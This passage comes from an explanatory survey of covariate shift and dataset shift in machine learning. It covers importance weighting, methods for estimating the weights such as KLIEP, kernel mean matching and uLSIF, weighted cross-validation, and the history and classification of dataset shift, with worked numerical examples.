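Shimodaira proved which weights minimize the expected Kullback–Leibler loss, a measure of how far the predicted label probabilities are from the true ones, when the sample is very large. If the model is misspecified, the best weight is the density ratio p_te(x) / p_tr(x). If the model is correct, it is best to weight every example equally, which is ordinary maximum likelihood.

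Feng and Tian explain the second result by noting that, at every value of x, the true P(y|x) has the lowest expected loss of any prediction. A family that contains the true P(y|x) therefore has the same best member whatever the distribution of inputs. Weights do not change what the model converges to as the sample grows, but they make the estimate noisier. If the three labels were scattered around a true straight line with the same noise variance σ², errors in estimating the line would add about 3.1σ²/n to the test error without weights and 4.7σ²/n with them. Weighting would thus increase this added error by about half and bring no benefit.

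Shimodaira illustrated the theory with numerical examples and Monte Carlo simulations of polynomial regression. In one example, which Kisamori and colleagues reuse as a test problem, the data follow the curve y = −x + x³ with added noise. The 100 training inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, while the test inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The curve falls near zero, where the test inputs are centred, but turns upwards at about 0.58, close to the mean of the training inputs.

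With unlimited data, an unweighted straight-line fit gives the best line for the training distribution, which has a slope of 0.5, while a weighted fit gives the best line for the test distribution, which has a slope of −0.73. The unweighted line therefore gets the direction of the relationship wrong for the test cases. Its mean squared distance from the true curve is 0.20 on the test distribution, against 0.004 for the weighted line. Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 42 out of 100, a small loss for such a large improvement. If the model were a cubic instead, it would be correct, and both fits would converge to the true curve.

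### Weights raised to a power

Shimodaira found that something between full weighting and no weighting works best for samples of moderate size. One way to do this is to raise each importance weight w(x) to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives every example a weight of 1, and λ = 1 gives the full importance weights. Lower powers pull extreme weights towards 1, which reduces the variance of the estimate but leaves some of the bias.

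*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the least-squares fit for each value of λ. The table applies this formula to the three points. In the last two columns, the labels have added noise with a standard deviation of 3. The errors exclude the noise in the test labels, which no model can predict.

| Power λ | Weights at x = 0, 1, 2 | Effective share of sample | Test error, unlimited data | Test error, 1,000 noisy examples | Test error, 50 noisy examples |
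|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| ½ | 0.47, 1, 2.12 | 76% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.22, 1, 4.5 | 40% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.05 |

Full weights are the best of the three with 1,000 examples. With 50, the square roots of the weights do better than full weights or no weights, because they remove most of the bias while adding much less variance than full weights do. The figures for 50 examples are rough, since the formula is meant for large samples.

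A researcher cannot read the best λ from such a table without knowing the true curve and the amount of noise. Shimodaira therefore derived a variant of Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. A model's loss on its own training data is usually lower than its expected loss on new data, because the model was fitted to those examples. An information criterion adds a correction for this difference. Shimodaira's version estimates the expected loss on the test distribution, and the researcher picks the weights that give the lowest estimate. The estimate also relies on importance weights, so it is least reliable when a few examples have most of the weight.

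Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a single λ ignores uncertainty about which value is right. They instead fit the model at several values of λ and average the predictions, using the data to decide how much each fit contributes. They prove that when the model is misspecified and the sample is large enough, this average is as good as the best possible one. When the model is correct, an added penalty concentrates the average near the unweighted fit.

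Another alternative changes the formula for the weights. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe relative weights, which divide the test density by a mixture of both densities:

p_te(x) / [(1 − λ) p_tr(x) + λ p_te(x)]

A relative weight can never exceed 1/λ, however rare the input is in training, so at λ = 0.1 no example can have a weight above 10. Like raising weights to a power, this improves stability but adds some bias.

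### When the weights have infinite variance

No weight exceeds 4.5 in the three-point example, but with continuous inputs the weights often have no maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the statistics blog Three-Toed Sloth, considers two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost identical, but their density ratio grows without limit as x increases. The huge weights do no harm in this case because they occur only at inputs that are extremely improbable under both distributions. The effective sample size is still 99.7% of the actual sample size.

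The quantity that matters is the average squared weight, E_tr[w²], which equals 1 plus the variance of the weights. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, use it to limit how far a model's true test risk R(f) can exceed its weighted training loss. For a fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1 and weights no larger than M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

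R(f) ≤ weighted loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 E_tr[w²] log(1/δ) / n)

For a classifier with 1,000 examples, the three-point weights and a δ of 5%, the true error rate is at most 13 percentage points above its weighted error rate. Without shift, M and E_tr[w²] would both be 1, and the margin would be 8 points. Cortes and colleagues also prove a guarantee for weights with no maximum, provided E_tr[w²] is finite, but in its simplest form the margin shrinks more slowly as n grows.

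For normal inputs with equal variances, E_tr[w²] = exp(d²), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation leaves an effective sample of 37%, and a shift of two leaves less than 2%. Small shifts in many inputs can also shrink the effective sample this much, because E_tr[w²] multiplies across independent inputs. If ten independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, the effective sample falls to 8%, compared with 78% for one such shift.

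Changes in spread can be worse. If the test variance is at least twice the training variance, E_tr[w²] is infinite, and so is the variance of the weights. Cortes and colleagues discuss training inputs with standard deviation 1 and test inputs with standard deviation 10. This case is hard even though the two distributions have the same mean and overlap everywhere, because about three quarters of test inputs lie more than 3.3 from the mean, where only one training example in 1,000 falls. An example at 3.3 has a weight of about 22 and one at the mean has a weight of 0.1, so one outlying example counts as much as 220 central ones.

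In such cases the weighted loss is still unbiased, but its average over all possible samples depends on rare samples with enormous weights. In a typical sample of 1,000 from this distribution, the average weight is closer to 0.3 than 1, so the estimated loss is usually too low. This may help explain why Kouw and Loog, cited by Kimura and Hino, found in experiments that weighted estimates consistently understated the true error. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n prevents the average weight from being too low, but a few examples can still dominate the estimate.

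Cortes and colleagues also ran an experiment in which points in a plane had one label inside a circle and another outside it. The classifiers were straight lines touching the circle. The training and test distributions were each a mixture of two normal distributions, and they shared one of their two centres. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the test one, slightly above the threshold of about 0.71 for the weights to have finite variance, weighting found a good classifier fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples and varied widely between runs. The method used the exact weights, so estimation errors did not cause the failure.

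### Selection bias as covariate shift

Shimodaira compared two distributions without specifying how the difference arose. Four years later, Zadrozny started from the selection variable s of the econometricians and derived weights of the same kind. If selection depends on x alone, the earlier formula for a selected sample reduces to

P(x | s=1) = P(x) P(s=1|x) / P(s=1)

The population is the test distribution, so the importance weight is

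w(x) = P(x) / P(x | s=1) = P(s=1) / P(s=1|x)

This weight follows Horvitz and Thompson's rule of dividing by the probability of selection, except that it is also multiplied by the constant P(s=1). Zadrozny proved that the expected weighted loss in the selected sample equals the expected loss in the population, for any classifier and any loss, as long as every input has some chance of selection.

The three-point example can also be described as sample selection. Suppose a population has the test probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and a sample includes every case at x = 0, 22% of the cases at x = 1 and 4.9% of those at x = 2. The sample has the training probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and P(s=1) / P(s=1|x) gives the same weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5.

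Zadrozny distinguishes four cases by what selection can depend on, and these cases need different corrections. She notes that three of them have standard names in the statistics of missing data.

| Selection depends on | Name in the missing-data literature | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| neither x nor y | missing completely at random | none needed |
| x alone | missing at random | weight by P(s=1) / P(s=1\|x) |
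| y alone | | weight by P(s=1) / P(s=1\|y), as Manski and Lerman did |
| both | not missing at random | more information or assumptions, as in Heckman's model |

Zadrozny's theorem assumes that s is independent of y given x, although Amos Storkey's chapter in the 2009 book on dataset shift describes her work as a study of selection on y. She argues that this case matters most for prediction, where researchers can add variables that affect only selection to x, which Heckman kept out. She accepts that the assumption may still be false, but considers it more realistic than the usual assumption that the sample is random.

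Zadrozny demonstrated the correction on records of charity donations. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. She drew 1,000 samples in which donors with the four lowest income levels had a 30% chance of selection and the others a 90% chance. Donations rise with income, so the plain averages of these samples were consistently too high. With weights of 2 for the lower-income group and 0.67 for the higher-income group, the estimates centred on 15.62 but varied slightly more from sample to sample than the plain averages. Zadrozny set the selection probabilities herself, so the test confirms the theorem but does not show how well the method works when the probabilities are unknown or selection also depends on the size of the donation.

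The example estimates an average and fits no model. Zadrozny considers the correction more important for measuring a classifier's error than for training it. Some classifiers learn the right P(y|x) from a sample selected on x, given enough data, but their average error still depends on how common each input is, so measuring it on a selected sample requires the weights. The probabilities P(s=1|x) can come from a model that predicts s from x, as in the first step of Heckman's method. Fitting this model requires the inputs of cases outside the sample but not their labels. In a medical study, for example, researchers may know the age and symptoms of patients who did not receive a treatment, although they cannot know how they would have responded to it.

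## How are the weights estimated from unlabelled data?

The weights in the three-point example came from known probabilities. In practice, a researcher has labelled training examples and some unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, such as the emails in a new user's inbox before anyone has marked the spam. In principle, these data are enough to estimate the importance weight p_te(x) / p_tr(x), because it depends only on the inputs.

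### Estimating two densities and dividing

The obvious method is to estimate each density from its own sample and then divide. A kernel density estimator places a small bell curve on every data point and averages the curves:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ (2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−‖x − xₖ‖² / 2σ²)

Here d is the number of inputs, and the width σ controls how far each point's influence spreads. The method can work well with one or two inputs, but the number of examples required for a given accuracy grows exponentially with d. Cutting the range of each input into ten intervals gives ten cells for one input and ten billion for ten inputs, so with ten inputs a sample of 1,000 leaves almost every cell empty.

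Dividing by the estimated training density then magnifies errors where that density is small. Where the training density is 0.5, an error of 0.005 changes the weight by about 1%. Where it is 0.01, underestimating it by 0.005 doubles the weight. Inputs that are rare in training often have the largest weights, so the least accurate weights are often the ones that most affect the result.

The ratio can also be much simpler than either density. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and 1,000 test inputs from the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first dimension. The true weight is exp(x₁ − ½) for every d, but a density estimator still has to model all d dimensions. As d rose from 1 to 20, the error in the weights rose sharply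 for kernel density estimation. Methods that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors, provided their settings suited the data.

### Kernel mean matching

In 2006, Jiayuan Huang and colleagues introduced kernel mean matching, a direct method that chooses weights to make the training inputs resemble the test inputs on average.

In the three-point example, the mean of x is 0.65 in training and 1.35 in the test distribution. The correct weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5 raise the training mean to 1.35, but so do weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 6. Only the correct weights also match the test mean of x², which is 2.25.

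With continuous inputs, no short list of averages is generally enough. A kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, makes it possible to match infinitely many averages without calculating them one by one. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. If xᵢ and xⱼ are training inputs and zₖ are test inputs, the method chooses the weights wᵢ that minimise

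½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (n_tr / n_te) Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢ K(xᵢ, zₖ)

Each weight must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, and the average weight must be close to 1. The part after the minus sign favours training inputs similar to many test inputs. The part before it penalises large weights on training inputs that are similar to each other, so inputs in a cluster split the weight among them. The whole problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software solves reliably.

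σ is hard to choose. If the kernel is very narrow, it treats no two inputs as similar, and the objective is lowest when all the weights are equal, so the correction disappears. Researchers usually choose such settings by testing them on held-out data, but kernel mean matching gives weights only for the training inputs, with no formula for new ones. A popular rule sets σ to the median distance between data points, but Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, see no strong justification for it. Bickel (2009), in *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions*, later derived a formula for new inputs by showing that the method approximates a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained to separate training inputs from test inputs.

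### KLIEP

Sugiyama and colleagues designed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, to solve the problem of choosing σ. It estimates the weight as a function that applies to any input:

ŵ(x) = Σ α_ℓ K(x, c_ℓ)

The centres c_ℓ are up to 100 randomly chosen test inputs, because the weights tend to be large where test inputs are common. The coefficients α_ℓ cannot be negative.

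Multiplying the training density by ŵ(x) gives an estimate of the test density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true test density and this estimate:

E_te[log(p_te(x) / (ŵ(x) p_tr(x)))] = E_te[log(p_te(x) / p_tr(x))] − E_te[log ŵ(x)]

Only the last term depends on the coefficients. KLIEP therefore maximises the average of log ŵ(x) over the test inputs, while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over the training inputs equal to 1. Without that constraint, making every weight larger would increase the objective without limit. For the three points, KLIEP maximises 0.10 log w₀ + 0.45 log w₁ + 0.45 log w₂ subject to 0.45w₀ + 0.45w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 1, and the solution is again 0.22, 1 and 4.5.

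To choose the width σ, the researcher sets aside some of the test inputs. For each candidate width, they fit ŵ using the rest and average log ŵ(x) over the inputs set aside, then choose the width with the highest average. This splits only the test inputs, which are often plentiful, so the smaller training sample can be used in full.

In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) tested the method on five regression and four classification datasets with 7 to 21 inputs. They created the shift by making cases with a low value of one randomly chosen input less likely to enter the test set. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time with 100 training examples and 500 test inputs. They kept the predictive models small so that they would be misspecified. The table shows the test error relative to that of the same model without weights.

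| Source of the weights | Average of nine datasets | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KLIEP | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Kernel mean matching, σ = 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Kernel mean matching, σ = 1 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Two kernel density estimates | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression classifier | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.38 |

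KLIEP was the only method that did not increase the average error on any dataset, but it reduced the error by only 5% on average. The error without weights had a standard deviation of 38% between runs, so a researcher with a single training sample might not notice the difference. On one dataset, KLIEP reduced the error by 1%, while the two density estimates reduced it by 13%.

The results of kernel mean matching depended heavily on its kernel width, σ. With σ = 0.01 the method had almost no effect, and with σ = 1 it nearly doubled the error on one dataset. With the best width tested, it did almost as well as KLIEP, but a researcher without test labels would not have known which width to choose.

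### Least-squares importance fitting

KLIEP needs repeated numerical steps to find its coefficients, and it has to run again for every width under consideration. Kanamori and colleagues reduced the computation by replacing the logarithm with a squared error:

½ E_tr[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½ E_tr[ŵ(x)²] − E_te[ŵ(x)] + a constant

The true weight w(x) is unknown, but an estimate ŵ(x) can still be fitted by minimizing its mean squared error over the training distribution. Expanding the square gives the training average of ŵ(x)², minus twice the training average of ŵ(x) w(x), plus a term that doesn't depend on ŵ and can be ignored. Since w(x) p_tr(x) = p_te(x), the training average of ŵ(x) w(x) equals the test average of ŵ(x). The training average of ŵ(x)² and the test average of ŵ(x) can both be estimated from unlabelled data.

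In the unconstrained version of the method, called uLSIF, the coefficients have an exact formula:

α = (H + γI)⁻¹ h

The matrix H contains the training averages of the products K(x, c_ℓ) K(x, c_m), and the vector h contains the test averages of K(x, c_ℓ). I is the identity matrix, and γ is a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The method replaces any negative coefficient with zero.

In the three-point example, each value of x can have its own coefficient. H then has 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on its diagonal, and h is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. With no penalty, dividing h by the diagonal gives the correct weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5. With a penalty of γ = 0.1, the weights are 0.18, 0.82 and 2.25. The penalty shrinks the largest weight the most, and that weight depends on the fewest training examples.

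The formula also makes σ and γ quick to choose. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one data point at a time, fits the model to the others and scores it on the removed point. For uLSIF, a matrix identity gives all these scores with about as much computation as a single fit.

Kanamori and colleagues illustrated uLSIF with 200 training inputs centred at 1 and 1,000 test inputs centred at 2, the test inputs having half the spread. A kernel width of 0.1 made the estimated weights too peaked and a width of 1 made them too smooth, while cross-validation selected 0.3. In their wider comparison, uLSIF was about as accurate as the best existing method, but faster.

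### A classifier that separates training from test inputs

A researcher can also obtain the weights from an ordinary classifier. The researcher pools the training and test inputs, ignores the original labels and trains the classifier to predict which set each input came from. Let q(x) be the estimated probability that an input x came from the test set. By Bayes' rule,

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = n_te p_te(x) / (n_tr p_tr(x))

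Rearranging gives the importance weight:

w(x) = (n_tr / n_te) × q(x) / (1 − q(x))

Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs and 500 test inputs from the three-point distributions. About 100 training inputs and 225 test inputs have x = 2, so q ≈ 225 / 325 ≈ 0.69 and the odds are about 2.25. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 / 500 gives the correct weight of 4.5.

The formula resembles Zadrozny's weight, but the classifier compares the training inputs with a separate sample from the test distribution, not with rejected cases.

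With logistic regression, the estimated weight is the exponential of a linear function of the inputs. The true weight in the experiment with shifted normal distributions, exp(x₁ − ½), has this form, but in other problems the form may be wrong. The classifier must also estimate probabilities accurately, not just predict the right class. Changing a probability from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the odds from 49 to 99, so a small error can double a weight.

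Kanamori and colleagues cite uses of this approach from 1998 and 2004. Bickel developed a version that fits the weights and the predictive model together, reasoning that the best settings for each depend on the other. Bickel tested both this and the simpler two-stage version on three problems with real shift.

The first was spam filtering, with a training set of 1,000 emails from various sources and test emails from nine people's inboxes. Without weights, the filter wrongly rated a legitimate email as more likely to be spam than an actual spam email in about 0.6% of pairs. With about 1,000 unlabelled emails from the user's inbox, the best combined model reduced these errors by an average of 30%. The two-stage version and kernel mean matching did about as well, but using two kernel density estimates did not beat the unweighted filter.

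In the second test, a classifier learned from papers written before 1996 to tell machine learning papers from networking papers, then sorted papers written after 1996. The unweighted classifier again made few errors, misranking about 0.2% of pairs. Bickel's combined models reduced these errors by 15%, whereas kernel mean matching did far worse than no weighting.

The third test was landmine detection from radar images, with one minefield for training and another for testing. The unweighted model ranked a mine above safe ground in only 64% of pairs, and the best weighting methods raised that figure by less than one percentage point. Kernel mean matching was among the best, although it had failed on the research papers.

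These results may overstate how well all the weighting methods perform, because Bickel chose their settings using labelled data from a similar shift, such as another person's inbox. A practitioner may not have such data.

### What the objectives have in common

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori later brought these methods into one framework based on the Bregman divergence. For a convex function g, this is the gap at the true weight w between g and its tangent at the estimate ŵ:

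g(w) − g(ŵ) − g′(ŵ)(w − ŵ)

Averaging the gap over the training distribution gives an objective for estimating the weights. If g(t) = t²/2, the gap is ½(w − ŵ)², and its average is the least-squares objective. If g(t) = t log t − t, the average is KLIEP's objective with a penalty in place of its constraint. Another choice of g gives logistic regression.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough function for ŵ, all these objectives give the same weights. With limited data, they differ in how heavily they penalise errors in large weights. If an estimate is a third too low, least squares penalises the error 100 times as much when the true weight is 4.5 as when it is 0.45. KLIEP's objective penalises it ten times as much, and logistic regression with equal sample sizes about three times as much. Least squares therefore prioritises the largest weights, for which there are usually the fewest training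 examples. Sugiyama and colleagues used the same framework to derive a new method designed to be robust.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

After estimating the weights, the researcher still has to choose a predictive model, such as a straight line or a curve. The usual method is k-fold cross-validation, which divides the labelled data into k parts, fits the model to all but one part, measures its loss on the remaining part and repeats this for each part. Under covariate shift, the average loss estimates the risk on the training distribution instead of the test distribution. In the three-point example, ordinary cross-validation would select the unweighted line, which does worse on the test distribution.

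Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight:

score = (1/k) Σⱼ (1/|Tⱼ|) Σ w(x) L(y, fⱼ(x))

Here Tⱼ is the part held out, fⱼ is the model fitted to the other parts, and the inner sum covers the examples in Tⱼ. Because the held-out examples did not influence fⱼ, the weighting identity applies to it as to any fixed model. If each part contains one example, the expected score is exactly the test risk of a model fitted to n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any model and any loss, but it assumes that the weights are correct. The score therefore cannot be used to choose between different sets of weights, so it is useful that KLIEP, uLSIF and the classifier each have their own score.

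Sugiyama and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data. They fitted a straight line to 150 points from a curve, raising each point's weight to a power between 0 and 1 to control how strongly the points were weighted. They chose the power by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing the best power each time would have given 0.069.

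The gains were much smaller on real data from brain–computer interfaces, which translate electrical activity at the scalp into commands. Signals change between recording sessions, so a classifier trained in one session may work less well in the next. The 14 datasets came from five people and had two to six inputs each. With so few inputs, Sugiyama and colleagues could estimate the weights by fitting a normal distribution to each session and dividing one density by the other. The unlabelled inputs came from the first half of the new session and the test cases from the second half.

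When weighted cross-validation was used to choose the strength of the weights, weighting beat the unweighted classifier on five datasets, did worse on one and made no difference on eight. The average error over all 14 fell from 19.6% to 18.9%. With ordinary cross-validation it was 19.1%, so most of the small gain came from the weights rather than from the weighted cross-validation. The best possible strength for each dataset would have given 18.2%. For each person, weighting tended to help more in sessions with a larger estimated shift, but the person with the largest estimated shifts gained nothing on any of three datasets.

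## How did "dataset shift" become a named problem?

By the time machine learning researchers were estimating importance weights, people in several other fields had met similar problems and given them other names. Credit analysts spoke of reject inference, because lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. Data mining researchers studied concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and labels changes as new data arrive, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on it in 1998. Others worked on class imbalance, where one label is much rarer than the rest. Language researchers used the term domain adaptation for adjusting a model trained on labelled data from one source, such as public collections of email, to data from another, such as one person's inbox. Jiang (2008), in *A Literature Survey on Domain Adaptation of Statistical Classifiers*,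 described class imbalance, covariate shift and sample selection bias as special cases of domain adaptation already studied under separate names.

Even specialists in these methods used the terms differently. At the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), Sugiyama and Storkey presented *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*, which applied "covariate shift" to any difference between the training and test distributions. At the same conference, Huang, Gretton and colleagues presented *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, which gave "sample selection bias" as the common name for that situation.

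### The workshop and the book

On 9 December 2006, Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama, Anton Schwaighofer and Neil Lawrence held a NIPS workshop on the subject in Whistler, Canada. In their announcement, *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, they assumed that P(y|x) stays the same and P(x) differs. They wanted to find out when accounting for the difference helps and how best to do it.

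One attendee had doubts about this assumption. *Learning when test and train inputs have different distributions* (2007), a post on a language processing blog, praises the theory but says that both P(x) and P(y|x) were changing in the problems the attendee had met. The attendee found none of the practical results convincing, because most came from unrealistic datasets.

The post also describes an objection by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David, who called the assumption of a constant P(y|x) vacuous. Suppose a researcher adds an input that records whether a case comes from the training or the test distribution. A single P(y|x) then holds for both distributions, however different they are. This makes the covariate shift assumption true by definition, but it destroys overlap, because no training example has the value that marks test cases. The assumption is therefore useful only together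 with overlap.

The workshop led to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a book edited by the four organisers and published by MIT Press, dated 2009. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit it with the first use of the term "dataset shift". The book covered any change in the joint distribution, a wider subject than the workshop's. Most of the chapter authors had attended or spoken at the workshop, and Amos Storkey's opening chapter has almost the same title as Storkey's recorded talk, *When Training and Test Distributions are Different*.

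The book has four parts. The introductory part contains Storkey's classification of shifts and a chapter on induction by the philosopher David Corfield. The theoretical part has chapters by Matthias Hein on selection bias, Lars Kai Hansen on Bayesian prediction and Ben-David on domain adaptation. Five chapters on methods follow, and the book ends with a few pages of comments by some of the authors.

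The part on methods, "Algorithms for Covariate Shift", fills pages 85 to 198, more than half of the 206 pages before the references. No other type of shift has its own part. The methods covered include Shimodaira's information criterion, kernel mean matching and Bickel's combined model. Two chapters also deal with active learning, in which a researcher chooses which inputs to have labelled, so P_tr(x) differs from P_te(x) by design. Only the part's last chapter, on an adversary who deletes features, takes a very different approach.

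In the preface, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues name three recurring themes. The first is how a model's flexibility affects its behaviour under shift, and in particular whether a correct or sufficiently rich model of P(y|x) is immune. The second is whether researchers can find projections of the data, such as a subset or combination of the inputs, that make the training and test distributions more alike while keeping the information needed for prediction. The third is whether new forms of weighted likelihood and cross-validation can be made robust to covariate shift.

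### Storkey's six types

Storkey sorted shifts by how the data arose. Each type has a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a dark node marks the part that may change between training and test. In the table below, s is the selection variable and x₀ is an underlying quantity that nobody observes directly.

| Type | Arrows | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x → y | P(x) | P(y\|x) |
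| Prior probability shift | y → x | P(y) | P(x\|y) |
| Sample selection bias | x → y; x and y → s | which cases enter the data | P(x, y) in the population |
| Imbalanced data | y → s | the share of each label kept, by design | P(x\|y) |
| Domain shift | x₀ → y; x₀ → x | how x₀ is recorded as x | P(y\|x₀) |
| Source component shift | source → x and y | the proportions of the sources | P(x, y) within each source |

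Storkey uses the smoking ban as his example of covariate shift. A correct model of P(y|x) needs no adjustment for the shift, and he doubts that weighting has more than a computational benefit.

Prior probability shift does require a remedy. If the researcher knows the new P(y), they can correct the model by combining it with the learned P(x|y) using Bayes' rule. If P(y) is unknown, the test inputs contain evidence about it. In the earlier fever example, the infection causes fever in 80% of infected people, and 10% of everyone else has a fever. If a share p of patients is infected, the share with a fever is 0.1 + 0.7p. In the training data p was 10%, so 17% of patients had a fever. If 10.7% of patients at a new clinic have a fever, p must be about 1%.

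With 1,000 patients, chance alone could easily move the fever rate by one percentage point, and the estimate of p by 1.4 points. Storkey therefore recommends starting with a prior distribution over the possible values of P(y) and updating it with the test inputs. The final prediction is an average over those values, weighted by their probability. For example, an inbox full of typical spam words would make a spam rate of 70% far more plausible than a rate of zero.

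Storkey also gives examples of sample selection bias outside surveys. A roadside speed camera records too many fast drivers, because fast cars pass it more often. If equal numbers of cars on a motorway travel at 80 and 120 km/h, 60% of the cars that pass in an hour are fast ones, and the average recorded speed is 104 km/h instead of 100. Selection can also cause regression to the mean. When officials introduce a health programme in the regions with the highest rates of an illness, the rates will probably fall even if the programme does nothing, because some of those regions had an unusually bad year. The bias can be corrected by modelling the selection, as Heckman did. This is easy for the speed camera, because the chance of selection is proportional to speed, so weighting each car by 1/speed restores the average of 100.

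Imbalanced data are a deliberate form of selection. A lender with millions of repaid loans and few defaults may discard most of the repaid ones to save computation. The lender knows the selection probabilities, so the correction is exact. Jiang gives the formula:

P_te(y|x) = r(y) P_tr(y|x) / Σ r(y′) P_tr(y′|x), where r(y) = P_te(y) / P_tr(y)

Suppose 1% of loans default. The lender trains a model on all the defaults and one in 99 of the repaid loans, so each group makes up half of the training data. Then r is 0.02 for defaults and 1.98 for repaid loans. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of default, the corrected chance is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%.

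Storkey observes that practitioners often skip this step, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to work better. Skipping it amounts to a judgement about costs. A lender who rejects everyone with an uncorrected default probability above 50% is rejecting everyone with a true probability above 1%. That makes sense if a default costs the lender 99 times as much as turning away a good customer.

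In domain shift, the meaning of the measurements changes. Suppose prices and wages double after a lender has trained a model on applicants' incomes. Let x₀ be income in constant prices. The chance of default for a given x₀ is the same as before, but an income recorded as 30,000 now buys what 15,000 used to buy, so P(y|x) has changed. The lender can estimate the map between the two scales by comparing the distributions. If the median recorded income has doubled, the lender can divide every new income by two. Storkey gives the example of correcting brightness in photographs of a similar scene from two cameras. The method relies on the distribution of x₀ being similar in both datasets. If real incomes had also risen by half, recorded incomes would have tripled, and dividing by three would wrongly remove the real increase.

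According to Storkey, source component shift may be the most common type. It occurs when the data come from several sources with different characteristics and the proportions of the sources change. Suppose two factories make the same part, and the same share of each factory's parts has a rough surface. At factory A, 20% of the rough parts are faulty, and at factory B 60% are. If A supplies 80% of the parts, 28% of all rough parts are faulty. If A's share falls to 20%, the figure rises to 52%, although neither factory has changed. If the inputs included the factory, this would be an ordinary covariate shift.

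Storkey distinguishes three versions of this type. In the first, each case comes from a single unknown source, as with the factories. In the second, each measurement is an average over several sources. In the third, several factors influence every case, and their strengths change.

When each example comes from a single unknown source, the remedy is to estimate which source that is. Storkey works this out for two sources, one of which is absent from the test data. The method fits a separate regression to each source, giving less influence to training examples that the regression explains poorly. Importance weights depend only on x, but these source estimates also depend on the label. The sources are easiest to separate when their inputs hardly overlap, but the mixture then does little harm because each input already indicates its source.

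### When a conditional model is safe

The diagrams are claims about causes, and the choice of remedy depends on them. Storkey treats a shift as an intervention on one of the variables. Intervening on x leaves P(y|x) unchanged if x causes y, but intervening on y changes P(y|x) if y causes x. When nothing shifts, a model of P(y|x) can predict well in either case, because both factorisations describe the same joint distribution. Good performance in a stable setting is therefore no evidence that the model will still predict well after a shift.

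At the new clinic, where 10.7% of patients have a fever, the estimates depend heavily on which kind of shift is assumed. Under prior probability shift, 1% of patients are infected, and a patient with a fever has a 7% chance of infection. Under covariate shift, about 7% of patients are infected, and the chance of infection is still 47% with a fever and 2.4% without one. Both assumptions fit the unlabelled data perfectly. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously, and follows Storkey in using causal direction to choose between them. Infections cause fevers, so prior probability shift is the right choice for this disease.

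Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior probability shift. For instance, a fever rate of 5% would be impossible under this type of shift, because even uninfected people have a rate of 10%. Covariate shift is compatible with any fever rate, so the same data could never rule it out. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, in the setting it studies, data alone cannot distinguish the two types of shift.

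A few labels from the new clinic can show which kind of shift has occurred. Among 100 patients with a fever there, tests should find about 47 infections under covariate shift and about 7 under prior probability shift. Storkey says a practitioner would be negligent not to check a model in its real environment before relying on it, and that even a few labelled test cases are very informative.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes an exception to the causal rule. If the input completely determines the label, the covariate shift assumption holds even when y causes x. For example, if every photograph in a collection unmistakably shows either a cat or a dog, P(y|x) is always 0 or 1, and a larger share of cats will not change it. The textbook notes that methods based on label shift are still often preferable in such cases, because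 labels usually have far fewer dimensions than inputs and are easier to work with.

### Moreno-Torres and colleagues tidy the names

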